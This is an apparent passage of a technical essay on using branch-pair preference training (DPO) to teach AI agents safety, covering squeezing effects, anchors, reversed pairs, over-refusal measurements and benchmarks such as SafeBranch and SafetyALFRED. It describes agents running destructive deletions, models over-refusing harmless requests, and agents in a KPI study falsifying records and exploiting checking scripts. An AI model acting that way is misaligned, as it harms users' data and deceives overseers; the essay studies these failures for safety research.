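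Shared text after the point where the two answers differ is a bigger problem. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small to label the mood of short messages. When the answers were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen answer gained probability. When both answers continued with the same words, such as "sentiment based on my judgement", the chosen answer lost probability, and it lost more when the shared ending was longer. The JSON calls to `ls` and `rm` shown earlier also share text after the point where they differ.

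Their one-word result seems to contradict the collapse of "No" in favour of "Yes", but the two theories make different assumptions. If $h(p)$ is fixed, the chosen token cannot lose probability. Razin and colleagues let $h(p)$ change, as it does in a real network, so the chosen token can lose probability. The GPT-2 experiment also used words with opposite meanings, whereas the worst displacement came from pairs with similar meanings.

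### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) explain why the missing probability tends to go to the most likely remaining option. Taken alone, the half of DPO that pushes the rejected output down lowers that output's logit in the softmax and raises every other logit in proportion to its option's current probability. Unlikely options therefore get almost no boost. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, and it is strongest when the rejected option was already unlikely.

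For example, suppose B has a probability of 0.60, listing 0.30, asking 0.09 and A only 0.01. One push of size 1 against A changes these to about 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.002. A lost only about 0.008, so most of B's 0.08 gain came from the two safe actions, listing and asking.

Ren and Sutherland looked for this effect by training models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs from general chat datasets. They tracked the chosen and rejected responses, along with rephrased versions and unrelated sentences. All of these became less likely during DPO. Only the text made up of the model's top choice at each position became more likely, with its average log-probability rising from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Such training mostly strengthens what was already most likely. If the agent's second choice is another way to delete the folder, training may therefore make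 that action more likely.

Branch pairs are partly protected from squeezing because both branches draw on the same softmax at the first token that differs. The push against `rm` raises the other logits in proportion to their probabilities, and the push towards `ls` lowers them by the same amounts, so the two effects cancel. This is why B's logit did not move in the four-action example. From the next token on, the branches have different contexts, so the effects no longer cancel. Squeezing can then affect the rest of the command and any text after it, and shared parameters can carry the change elsewhere. For this reason, short branches again look safer than long ones.

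The choice of rejected action matters too. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that squeezing is weaker when the rejected outputs are sampled from the model itself, because the model already considers them likely. A developer would therefore do better to use deletions the agent attempted as rejected examples than unusual ones from a script.

Ren and Sutherland made the rejected outputs more likely before DPO by including them in supervised fine-tuning. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. For an agent, however, this would mean first training it to take unsafe actions, such as deleting folders, and then training it not to. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply,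 and instead changes the optimiser to penalise that curvature.

### Remedies and their measured effects

The oldest remedy is an anchor, the supervised term described earlier. It sets a target for an absolute probability, which plain DPO does not. If the anchor raises the probability of asking to 0.90, then all deletion commands, including ones the developer never thought of, have a combined probability of at most 0.10. This limit holds only in situations where the probability of asking actually reaches 0.90.

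In experiments by Yuan and colleagues with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, the chosen summaries became steadily more likely under four methods with an anchor term and less likely under plain DPO. The anchor was not enough to solve the refusal problem, though. Razin and colleagues found that filtering out pairs with similar responses protected the refusal rate better than adding a supervised term. Both comparisons used ordinary text. An experiment on agents removed the anchor from Agentic-DPO, an agent training method, and its results appear later with the evidence on new tools.

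Fodeh and colleagues were concerned that, because DPO works on a sum over tokens, it can lower the probability of a crucial token in the chosen output as long as other tokens compensate. Their TAB-PO barrier is the selective anchor with the 87% threshold described earlier. In the four-action example, it would apply to the asking action from the start and stop once the agent was confident.

On the two text-extraction tasks, the full method's accuracy scores were on average 3.8 and 5.8 points out of 100 higher than those of supervised fine-tuning. It beat the best competing version of DPO in 39 of 42 comparisons. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, plain DPO lowered the main score on patient messages by 5.1 points, while the new method raised it by 5.4.

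The barrier's contribution to this is harder to determine. Cutting its weight to a fifth lowered performance by only about one point. Lowering the threshold from 87% to 25%, so that the barrier rarely acts, lowered the score on patient messages by 18 points. This is strange because the method should then be close to plain DPO, yet the main score fell to 61.6, well below the 74.8 that plain DPO achieved with the same model. Something else in the set-up probably contributed to the drop.

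*GAW-PO* weakens the penalty on the rejected output instead of strengthening the chosen one. For each rejected token, the method compares the gradient that would make the token more likely with the gradient for the chosen response and with the average gradient over all chosen responses. If the token's gradient points the same way as either, penalising the token would damage behaviour that the developer wants to keep, so the method reduces its penalty. The penalty weights range from 0.27 to 0.73, where 1 would be the full DPO penalty.

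The team trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on 209,000 single-turn pairs. Across 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and general knowledge, the new method averaged 41.99, against 41.02 for DPO. This comparison favors the new method, because the DPO model used a learning rate five times lower. In a fairer test, the team used the same learning rate for both and reduced β step by step. Plain DPO did best at a β of about 0.02 and had lost almost all its ability by 0.002, where the new method reached its highest average, 47.82.

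Most of that stability came from penalising rejected tokens less. The average was still 45.73 when every rejected token had the same weight of 0.489, and 44.46 when the weights were random. Choosing the weights by gradient scored about two points higher on average than using the uniform weight, and 13 points higher on one coding benchmark.

The softer penalty would not do much about command B. If A gets a weight of 0.5 in the four-action example and the step size stays the same, B's probability ends at 0.31 instead of 0.35, but A's ends at 0.38 instead of 0.31. The total probability of deletion is about 0.68, slightly higher than with plain DPO. The weights also stop the shared steps from canceling out if a developer trains on whole trajectories, because the chosen copy keeps its full weight and the rejected copy does not. To avoid this, the shared steps would have to go in the prompt.

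Neither Fodeh and colleagues nor the team behind the gradient weights tested agents, so it is unclear whether these gains carry over to tool calls. The most direct way to discourage command B is to add a second pair with the same prefix and B as the rejected action. Fodeh and colleagues found some evidence for this approach in text tasks, where using three rejected outputs per input instead of one raised scores by an average of 3.1 points on patient messages and 0.6 on scientific texts. But many commands can destroy a folder, and a developer can reject only those that come to mind or turn up in the agent's runs.

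Weakening the push against rejected outputs may also make an agent generalise less well. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) measured the effects of DPO's upward and downward pushes separately. The downward push had little effect on the model's final results on data like the training set, but it did affect results on unfamiliar data late in training. This may be part of why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning. A developer who softens the penalty on `rm -rf` to protect the safe action could therefore leave the agent less able to apply its training to new situations.

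## Why two different lessons can fit the same pairs

Even if training shifts probability from deletion to asking the user, as the developer hoped, the agent could have learned either command avoidance or risk recognition. If every rejected action in the data is a dangerous command in a dangerous situation, both lessons fit every training pair equally well, so minimising the loss doesn't determine which one the agent learns. Statisticians call this an identification problem, and adding more pairs of the same kind doesn't solve it.

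Branch pairs are prone to this problem because developers usually build them from runs that went wrong, as Lee and colleagues do. A run in which the agent rightly deleted a cache folder has no mistake to repair, so it never becomes a pair. A developer could collect 10,000 dangerous deletions this way, with `rm -rf` on the rejected side of every pair and never on the chosen side. An agent that simply stopped using `rm -rf` would do very well on that dataset.

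### A model with two parameters

A small model makes the problem concrete. Suppose the agent can either run a command or ask the user, and let $p$ be the probability that it runs the command. The log-odds of running it are

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = b + w\,r$$

Each command has its own $b$, which measures how readily the agent uses it. The number $r$ is 1 when the trajectory contains signs of danger, such as a folder with no known copy, and 0 when it doesn't. All commands share $w$, which measures how much those signs change this readiness. Command avoidance is a fall in $b$, and risk recognition is a fall in $w$.

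Let $b$ start at 2.2 for both `rm -rf` and `find -delete`, and let $w$ start at 0. The agent then runs either command 90% of the time, dangerous or not. Now train it on branch pairs that reject `rm -rf` in dangerous situations and choose asking. With only two actions, the quantity $m$ in the DPO loss becomes

$$m = -\beta\,(\Delta b + \Delta w\, r)$$

where Δ stands for the change since the start of training. Since $r$ is 1 in every pair, the loss depends only on the sum of the two changes. The gradient is also the same for both parameters, so they move by equal amounts. If training lowers each by 2, the log-odds of running `rm -rf` in danger fall from 2.2 to −1.8, or 14%.

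The table compares that even split with the two extremes. The last three rows all have the same loss.

| Change | `rm -rf`, danger | `rm -rf`, harmless | `find -delete`, danger | `find -delete`, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| $b$ −4, $w$ unchanged | 14% | 14% | 90% | 90% |
| $b$ −2, $w$ −2 | 14% | 55% | 55% | 90% |
| $b$ unchanged, $w$ −4 | 14% | 90% | 14% | 90% |

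With the even split, the agent is too cautious with `rm -rf`, running it on a harmless cache folder only 55% of the time. It also applies the lesson only partly to `find -delete`, which it still uses on the irreplaceable folder 55% of the time.

This is only an illustration, and a real network may not split the change evenly. The split depends partly on how strongly the model already represents the danger. If the signs of danger register as $r = 2$ instead of 1, the gradient for $w$ doubles, and so does the effect of each change in $w$. The danger term then accounts for four fifths of the total change. After the same fall to 14%, the agent runs `rm -rf` in harmless situations 80% of the time and `find -delete` in dangerous ones 27% of the time. If the signs are faint, at $r = 0.5$, the two percentages swap. The same pairs could therefore teach one model mostly to recognize risk and another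 mostly to avoid the command.

### Reversed pairs and varied commands

A developer can make the data favor one lesson over the other by adding pairs in which the same command is the right choice. For example, the developer can edit the disk-space trajectory as little as possible so that the folder holds only cache files. In the reversed pair built on this safe twin, running `rm -rf` is the chosen action and asking is the rejected one.

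Here $r$ is 0, so $w$ has no effect on the reversed pair. Lowering $b$ still helps with the original pair but now hurts on the reversed one. At the start of training the two pushes on $b$ cancel exactly, and only $w$ moves. If $b$ stayed at 2.2, $w$ would have to fall by the full 4, as in the bottom row of the table. In fact $b$ would drift upwards, because the push from the original pair weakens as its loss falls, while the push from the reversed pair continues.

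Another approach is to train on many commands with the same harmful effect. Each pair moves $w$ and the $b$ of its own command. With three commands, $w$ moves three times as far as each $b$, so $w$ changes by −3 and each $b$ by −1. The agent then runs a new command in a dangerous situation 31% of the time, compared with 55% when it trained on one command. With nine commands, that rate falls to 20%, and the agent runs a trained command in a harmless situation 86% of the time.

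Training needs harmless examples to separate caution about danger from caution about everything. Variety alone looks almost sufficient here only because the model has no term for general timidity, which would apply to every command in every situation. If we add that term and all the training pairs are dangerous, it gets exactly the same gradient as $w$. With nine commands, both fall by about 1.9. The agent then runs a new command in dangerous situations only 17% of the time, but it also runs new commands in harmless situations only 58% of the time.

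If the reversed pairs all use `rm -rf`, the network could learn to respond to danger only with that command, a rule that would fit both the original and the reversed pairs. Varying the commands makes this narrow rule less useful, so a developer who wants the network to recognize risk needs both reversed pairs and varied commands.

### Evidence from text classifiers

Reversed pairs for agents adapt an older idea. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of positive and negative film reviews without making unnecessary changes. One worker turned "one of the worst ever scenes" into one of the wildest and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

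A small neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of new originals correctly but only 55.7% of rewritten ones, little better than guessing. After training on both kinds, it scored 81.7% on originals and 92.0% on rewrites. The original reviews contained accidental patterns, such as a link between a film's genre and the reviewer's verdict. With the rewrites added, the same genre words appear with both verdicts and no longer help the classifier, just as `rm -rf` no longer predicts the rejected action once reversed pairs are in the data. BERT, a larger pretrained model, lost less accuracy on rewritten film reviews, but it lost more than 30 points on rewritten examples in a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another.

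*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) describes the underlying fault as a systematic gap in the data. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the words "sleeping" and "cat" almost never occur in pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. A model can use these words to rule out that answer without understanding either sentence. An ordinary test won't reveal this, because its examples come from the same source and have the same gap. Gardner and colleagues had experts edit test examples from ten datasets so that the right answer changed, and model performance fell by up to 25%. They caution that such tests can only reveal failures, since no set of edits covers every nearby case. A dataset that contains only dangerous deletions has the same kind of gap, because it lacks harmless ones. *AgentBoundary* (2026), one of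 the agent tests built to expose this gap, varies how risky an action looks separately from whether it is allowed.

The most thorough use of the idea in safety is *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a classifier from Astroware AI that screens requests before they reach a language model. For every narrow type of harmful request, the developers generated harmless requests on the same topic with much of the same vocabulary. "Accelerant" and "pour pattern", for instance, appear both in requests for help with arson and in questions about fire investigation. The developers also applied the same disguises, such as role-play, to both harmful and harmless requests, so that a disguise would not signal harm.

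An early version of the classifier lacked this balance because its developers had translated only the harmful requests into other languages. It learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. A model could learn to treat `rm -rf` the same way if the command appeared only in examples of dangerous deletions.

The smaller HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 score of 90.9 out of 100 on seven benchmarks, compared with 87.0 for the best competitor, which has 7 billion. F1 penalises both missed harm and false alarms. HaloGuard's score reflects a whole pipeline of 1.26 million examples, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from the pairs.

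### Why ordinary benign data helps less

An easier but partial remedy is to mix in harmless tasks of any kind. In the small model, an example of the agent checking the weather or booking a flight raises the $b$ of the tool it uses and counteracts general timidity. It doesn't change the $b$ of `rm -rf`, so the agent becomes more willing to act overall but remains too cautious about deleting a cache folder.

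HaloGuard's developers make the same distinction between two kinds of false alarm. Some involve harmless requests that share their topic and vocabulary with harmful ones, and the developers use matched data for these. Others involve ordinary requests that an oversensitive classifier flags anyway, for which they use broad everyday data.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference in chat models. The researchers took harmful requests used to teach refusal and had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally and securely. Before training, a version of Llama 3 with its refusals removed refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests. After supervised fine-tuning, it refused 71%, even though benign examples had 80% of the weight in the loss.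 The model had learned to refuse in response to the harmless wording around the harm, and it refused looser paraphrases less often, at 45%.

They then compared two sets of benign training data: Alpaca, a general collection of about 22,000 instructions, and a matched set of 248 examples based on the cleaned-up requests. The model refused 99.1% of harmless database questions with Alpaca, but only 5.4% with the matched set. On general chat requests, it refused 57% with Alpaca and 21% with the matched set. The database questions are the closest to an agent's commands, because they routinely use words that sound dangerous, such as "drop" and "execute".

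After supervised fine-tuning with the matched set, the model complied with 8.0% of one set of harmful requests, compared with 1.4% after fine-tuning with Alpaca. With reinforcement learning instead, the rates were 25.3% and 8.2%. These figures are rough because the team identified refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". Still, a developer who adds reversed pairs for `rm -rf` should expect some additional dangerous deletions along with the useful ones.

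Agent developers have mostly used benign examples that aren't matched to the risky ones. For *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 28,705 trajectories in which the agent handles a risk safely. To keep the model from refusing too readily, they added 50,000 benign trajectories from existing tool-use datasets, none of which is a risk-free version of a risky trajectory.

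The effect on ordinary work was mixed. On AgentHarm, a benchmark with harmful tasks and harmless counterparts, the refusal rate rose from 28% to 75% while the score on harmless tasks barely changed, from 83.6 to 83.3. But on AgentDyn, which simulates changing tool environments, the share of benign tasks completed fell from 49% to 6%. Excess caution is one possible reason, but training on the benign trajectories alone had already cut that share to 25%, so those examples evidently contributed to the drop. The comparisons don't include a model trained on the safety data alone, so we can't tell how much over-refusal the 50,000 trajectories prevented.

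*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) comes closer to matched data. It trains agents on about 2,000 tasks, some harmful, some benign and some that the agent can complete either safely or unsafely. Classifying the request isn't enough to handle the last kind well, because the request is acceptable and safety depends on how the agent carries it out.

### When small edits teach too little

A safe twin also has a weakness, because an agent trained on it can learn that the edited detail matters but may also learn that no other detail does.

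Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, analyzed this in a linear model much like the one above, where some features determine the label and others only correlate with it. If the editors change every feature that determines the label whenever they flip it, training removes the weight from the correlated features, as intended. If they change only some, the determining features they leave alone look as irrelevant as the correlated ones, because they stay the same while the label flips. Joshi and He proved that edited data can then be worse than no edited data. Under their simplifying assumptions, this happens when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the total signal.

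They found the same pattern in a real model, RoBERTa, on the sentence-pair task. After training on 1,400 examples in which the edits only inserted words, it scored 79.3% on new examples of the same kind but 55.0% on examples where the edit added or removed a negation. When trained on the same number of ordinary examples, it scored 69.3% on the negation examples. Accuracy on a different dataset rose when they used a wider variety of edits with the same amount of data.

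Edits can also create new shortcuts. Negation words already tended to signal a contradiction in the original data, and the edited examples strengthened that link. On examples where a negation word does not mean contradiction, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 49.6%.

The same could easily happen with safe twins. Suppose a developer makes every one by renaming `old_backup` to `cache`. The right action then changes with the name, while two other facts that affect whether deletion is safe stay the same: whether a second copy exists and whether the user has approved the deletion. In the small model, $r$ would then mean "the folder is not called `cache`". The trained agent might delete a folder named `cache` that holds the only copy of someone's photographs. To avoid this, the developer needs several kinds of twin: one where a listing shows a verified copy, one where the user has named the folder for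 deletion, and one where a program can rebuild the files.

*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that adding edited examples helped on new data, but no more than a similar number of ordinary ones. However, the ordinary examples in that comparison already covered every label. A set of branch pairs from unsafe runs contains no harmless deletions, so reversed pairs have more to add.

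Making the edits less minimal may also help. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) generated looser rewrites with more varied language and found that in some settings these worked better than hand-made minimal edits for training sentiment classifiers. For an agent, that might mean changing the folder's contents, the user's wording and the preceding steps together, as long as the twin stays harmless. However, these broader edits also reintroduce incidental differences within the pair.

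### The case for minimal contrasts

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that the two outputs in a preference pair should be as similar as possible, because DPO will use any incidental difference between them to lower the loss.

To test this, they took answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had GPT-4-turbo revise them lightly, and used the revisions as the chosen answers. In a comparison set, GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen answers from scratch. The same strong model produced the chosen answers in both sets, so the sets differed mainly in how closely the two answers in each pair matched. After DPO, the best checkpoint trained on revisions scored 0.55 points higher than the original model on a benchmark of hard questions, while the best one trained on fresh answers scored 5 points lower.

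That is good evidence against loosely matched pairs, but weaker evidence for minimal revisions under plain DPO. Pairs of the model's own answers, ranked by GPT-4-turbo, gained 4 points with DPO. The revisions achieved their best gain, 7.65 points, only with a new loss that explicitly raises the probability of the chosen output and lowers that of the rejected one.

These results are compatible with Joshi and He's because the two experiments vary different things. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compare two outputs for the same input, whereas Joshi and He compare two inputs that call for different outputs. A branch pair is like the pairs in D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' experiment. Both its actions follow the same prefix, so the agent can't learn from the pair which facts in the prefix made the deletion dangerous, however closely the actions match. Close matching could even encourage command avoidance.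 If the pair contrasts `rm -rf` with `rm -ri`, the agent can lower the loss just by avoiding the `f`.

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) combine close contrasts with a change of context to train reward models, the separate scoring models that DPO does without. In some pairs, a language model changes one important quality of an answer, such as its accuracy, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. In others, they place two answers under an unrelated question and label them a tie, which teaches the reward model to ignore their differences when neither answer is relevant. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose by up to 5.4%, and by 13.2% in its safety category.

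An agent developer could use ties similarly, by marking "delete" and "ask" as tied in a trajectory where the folder holds only cache files. Plain DPO has no label for a tie, but the developer could add a loss term that is smallest when $m$ is zero. In the small model, this would hold $b$ close to its starting value of 2.2, so the agent would still delete cache folders about 90% of the time. A reversed pair would keep pushing $b$ higher and teach the agent that asking is a mistake. A tie may suit the disk-space example better, since asking about a cache folder is unnecessary but not wrong.

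## What agents trained on branch pairs do in new situations

Branch pairs drawn only from runs that went wrong could teach an agent either to avoid certain commands or to recognise risk, and testing it in new situations can help show which it learned. In August 2026, Lee and colleagues published what is probably the most direct test so far. They trained a simulated household robot on branch pairs, then gave it new tasks and unfamiliar objects. The agent completed far more tasks safely than before. It is less clear that it had learned to recognise danger, because a few simple habits could account for part of the gain.

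### How SafeBranch builds its pairs

The agent is Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model that reads images and text. It controls the robot by choosing one action at a time, such as opening a cabinet or wiping an object. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark that the tasks come from, which has 161 household tasks with 388 safety risks. Each risk has a condition that a program can check. Some conditions apply just before a risky action, but 75.8% apply afterwards. For example, once the agent has turned on the stove, it has to turn it off at some point.

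One task is to clean the dust off an electric fan with a paper towel and water from the sink. The agent turns on the sink, soaks the towel and proposes to wipe the fan, which is still running. A rule requires the fan to be off at this point, so the check fails before the robot wipes it. A critic model, GPT-4o, then uses the scene and the history to write a correction telling the agent to turn the fan off before wiping it with a wet towel. The system restores the simulator to its state before the wipe and asks the agent again, with the correction in its prompt. This time the agent switches off the fan. Switching off the fan becomes the chosen side of a branch pair, and wiping it while it runs becomes the rejected side.

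The same run yields a second pair. After wiping the fan, the agent declares the task finished while the water is still running. Another check at the end of the episode catches this, and the critic decides which step to return to. The agent has nothing to undo and only needs to add a step, so it turns off the sink. The pair contrasts that action with the premature declaration.

Before training, Lee and colleagues delete the critic's correction from the prompt so that the agent doesn't learn to rely on a hint it won't have later. Both answers in a pair then have the same prompt. Each answer also includes a sentence of reasoning, so the two differ in their stated reasons as well as their actions.

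The team ran 608 episodes, in which the checks fired 853 times. These events produced 753 pairs, or 743 after the team merged duplicates. A language model then judged whether the safe action followed from information in the shared prefix, whether the robot could carry it out without losing progress, and whether it removed the hazard. The model accepted 675 pairs, and the team kept 633 after its own review. Of these, 475 came from 78 training tasks, and the other 158 came from 32 tasks that the team had set aside for testing.

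Training starts with brief supervised fine-tuning on the safe actions, followed by ordinary DPO with β set to 0.1 and the shared prefix in the prompt.

### Results on held-out and altered tasks

The main measure is safe success, the share of tasks in which the agent reaches the goal and meets every safety condition its actions trigger. Lee and colleagues measured it on the 32 held-out tasks and on two altered sets. One adds an object to the scene, such as a bowl or a knife. The other replaces the target object in the instruction with a kind of object that is not the target of any original task.

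| Test set | Untrained | DPO on whole trajectories | Branch pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 held-out tasks | 0.031 | 0.000 | 0.281 |
| Added distractor object | 0.051 | 0.118 | 0.355 |
| Unseen target object | 0.048 | 0.075 | 0.469 |

On the held-out tasks, the untrained agent completed one task safely and the trained agent completed nine. Safety recall, the share of triggered conditions that the agent meets whether or not it finishes the task, rose from 0.273 to 0.467. It rose by 35 percentage points on the distractor set and by 50 on the unseen-object set.

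The agent's task success, which doesn't measure safety, also fell on all three sets, to 0.594, 0.819 and 0.694. Of the 32 held-out tasks, the trained agent failed to complete 13 and completed 10 unsafely. In nine of those ten, it left a hazard at the end.

The middle column of the table shows how much the shared prefix matters. The team used the same model, the DPO loss and an equal amount of data, but paired complete safe runs with complete unsafe ones. The resulting agent was hardly safer than the untrained one. Restricting the pairs to runs that had both completed the task made little difference, so mixing safety with success was not the only problem.

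Supervised fine-tuning on the safe actions alone reached 0.219 on the held-out tasks, or seven tasks against nine, so imitation accounts for much of the gain there. APO-zero, a loss from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' work on minimal contrasts, reached 0.219, 0.306 and 0.391 on the three sets when applied to the same pairs without the supervised warm-up. The pairs are evidently useful under more than one loss.

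The trained agent still had room for improvement. An untrained agent scored 0.406, 0.524 and 0.616 with GPT-4o as a critic checking its work at run time. The trained agent runs without a critic, but it misses hazards that the critic would have caught.

The published safe-success rates for the altered sets don't match their task counts. Lee and colleagues report a rate of 0.355 for the 147 tasks in the distractor set and 0.469 for the 138 in the unseen-object set, but no whole number of successes rounds to either rate. Swapping the task counts makes both rates fit, as 49 of 138 and 69 of 147. The results table may have the two sets switched, or the rates may leave out unfinished runs. If the sets are switched, safe success with unseen target objects rose from 0.051 to 0.355, still a sevenfold increase.

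### One seed and a favourable checkpoint

The figure of 0.281 is probably too high an estimate of what the method achieves, because the team saved the model several times during training and picked the version with the best safe success on the same 32 tasks for which they report results. That version came from step 30. Safe success fell to 0.161 by step 50, stayed between 0.10 and 0.14 from step 70 to step 130, and was 0.034 at step 150, about where the untrained agent started. By then the agent completed only 31% of the tasks, safely or not.

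All the training runs used a single random seed, and each task changes the score by 0.031. A rise from one task to nine is unlikely to be pure luck, with a chance of about 1% under a simple significance test. But that figure doesn't account for the fact that the team picked the best of seven saved versions. They chose versions of the other methods in the same way, so the comparison between methods is fairer than the absolute numbers.

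DPO on the branch pairs gave steadier results without the supervised warm-up, with safe success staying between 0.156 and 0.250 from step 50 to step 210. This makes it more likely that the pairs improve safety, though perhaps by less than in the headline result.

### What stays the same in the altered tasks

The best evidence that the agent recognises risk is its gain on unseen target objects, where an agent that had only memorised which precautions go with which objects should have failed. The data also gave the agent some reason to read the shared prefix, because in 390 of the 743 candidate pairs, explaining why the rejected action was unsafe required information about an earlier action or state.

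The unseen-object tasks keep the original sequence of actions and safety conditions. If the original instruction was to put a cleaning product in a cabinet and then close it, the altered version might name a different object, but the robot still has to close the cabinet. An agent can pass this test without considering whether the new object is dangerous.

The distractor set tests whether the agent still takes the same precautions in a more cluttered room. It is an even weaker test of how the agent handles new dangers. Some of the added objects, such as carving knives and power strips, are hazards themselves, but the safety conditions are those of the original task, so the score doesn't depend on how the agent treats these objects.

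The distractor set also probably includes tasks from training. Each original task has at most two variants, so the set's 147 variants require at least 74 original tasks, and the team had held out only 32. This would help explain why the agent did better on the distractor set than on the held-out tasks, although the altered tasks were supposed to be harder.

A good part of the gain could come from a habit of closing whatever is open and switching off whatever is on before finishing a task. Of the 853 times that the checks fired, 585 concerned hazards left at the end of a task, such as an open cabinet or a running tap. An agent could lower the loss on many of the resulting pairs by learning this habit, which would carry over to unseen objects because a cabinet needs closing whatever is in it. Even in the first fan pair, which comes from the check before an action, the safe answer is to switch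 something off. This explanation is an inference from the data, and Lee and colleagues did not test it.

Their breakdown by type of hazard gives a way to examine it. It covers the trained agent on all three test sets together.

| Hazard | Conditions met | Safety recall |
|---|---|---|
| Falling objects | 31 of 42 | 0.738 |
| Chemicals | 92 of 149 | 0.617 |
| Collision or tripping | 199 of 360 | 0.552 |
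| Electric shock | 11 of 32 | 0.344 |
| Food contamination | 15 of 48 | 0.312 |
| Fire | 8 of 36 | 0.222 |
| Water damage | 1 of 13 | 0.077 |

More than half of the benchmark's conditions concern collisions or tripping, and most of these require the agent to close a door or cabinet. An agent with a habit of closing things would therefore meet many of the conditions.

A habit of switching things off fits the figures less well. The agent met only 9 of the 49 fire and water conditions, which often involve a stove or sink that is still on. It did best on falling objects, where it has to move something or put it in a safe place, and neither habit would achieve that. So the agent seems to have learned several precautions to different degrees. If it had learned a general sense of danger, it might have done better on fire, although it may also have trouble seeing that a stove is on.

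The breakdown has no matching figures for the untrained agent, so it can't show where the improvement happened. Its totals also don't match the main results. Recall on the held-out tasks is 0.400 in the breakdown and 0.467 in the main results.

Untrained models are also better at cleaning up after a risky step than at taking precautions before it. Lu and colleagues found that, with only a general reminder to consider safety, Qwen2.5-VL-72B met 53.2% of the conditions that apply after a risky step but just 19.4% of those that apply before one. When the prompt told the model to list the possible risks before planning, the second figure rose to 52.7%. The model seems to have much of the relevant knowledge already but fails to use it until something prompts it to.

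### A second simulator

*SafetyALFRED*, a kitchen benchmark, provides clearer evidence of this gap between knowing and acting. Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on hazards such as a phone in the sink where the robot is about to wash a knife. They first asked each model whether the scene contained a hazard. Separately, they gave the model a household task and asked for its next action. The correct action was to deal with the hazard before continuing the task.

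Qwen3-VL-32B, the model used in SafeBranch, identified 57.2% of the hazards when it had a text description of the scene, but took the right corrective action in only 19.7% of cases. The gap was widest for appliance misuse, where it recognised 75.7% of the hazards and corrected 0.7%. When a second copy of the model inspected the scene and passed its findings to the acting copy, the correction rate for these hazards rose to 71.1%.

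Branch pairs may therefore work mainly by getting the agent to act on dangers it can already identify when asked. That would still count as risk recognition, provided the agent's behaviour changes with the danger. But answering "yes" to a question about hazards is weak evidence that a model can identify them, because nearly all the models also reported hazards in more than half of the scenes where Torres-Fonseca and colleagues had not planted any.

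The benchmark measures single decisions instead of complete runs. At each step, the model sees an image from a recorded run and the correct history up to that point, regardless of what it would have done itself. Every model therefore faces every hazard, but never has to deal with its own earlier mistakes. An answer counts only if it matches the one expected action.

Lee and colleagues call their test on SafetyALFRED transfer across simulators, but their appendix describes building 367 new branch pairs from SafetyALFRED, which implies that they trained the model again. If so, the test shows that the method works on another benchmark, but it doesn't show that what an agent learns in IS-Bench carries over to SafetyALFRED.

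The new pairs came from recorded runs, so the team had no simulator to roll back. Instead, they asked the model for an action at each hazard, then asked again with the type of hazard stated in the prompt. If the second answer matched the expected safe action, it became the chosen action in the pair. The method produced no usable pairs for food spoilage or for falls and trips, so those two categories became an unplanned test of generalisation.

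| Hazard | Training pairs | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 123 | 0.034 | 0.428 |
| Appliance misuse | 100 | 0.048 | 0.202 |
| Unsanitary conditions | 144 | 0.630 | 0.711 |
| Food spoilage | 0 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Falls and trips | 0 | 0.000 | 0.078 |

Overall accuracy rose from 0.274 to 0.438, almost entirely because of gains in the categories with training pairs. Accuracy did not improve on spoilage and improved only slightly on falls and trips. An agent that had learned to look out for danger in general should have improved more in those categories.

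These categories have no pairs because the model could not produce the expected action even after a hint about the type of hazard. On a more charitable reading, it may not have known what to do, or it may have chosen a sensible action that the scoring did not accept. Better risk recognition would not have raised its score in either case. A cleaner test would exclude from training a category where the model can produce the right action with a hint.

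### A null result with scarce data

In *First-Unsafe-Step Counterfactual DPO for KPI-Gaming in Autonomous LLM Agents*, Uyar, an independent researcher, tried a similar method on office-style tasks and found no benefit. The tasks give an agent a performance target (KPI) and rules that stand in the way of reaching it. An agent can cheat by falsifying records, hiding bad results or exploiting the script that checks its work.

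Uyar first needed examples of the model misbehaving. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model than the one in SafeBranch, committed serious violations in only 36 of 384 training runs. In each of those 36 runs, the method found the first serious violation and replaced that step with safe alternatives written from templates. This produced 72 pairs from only nine scenarios. In SafeBranch, the safety checks fired 853 times in 608 episodes, and the agent itself generated the safe actions.

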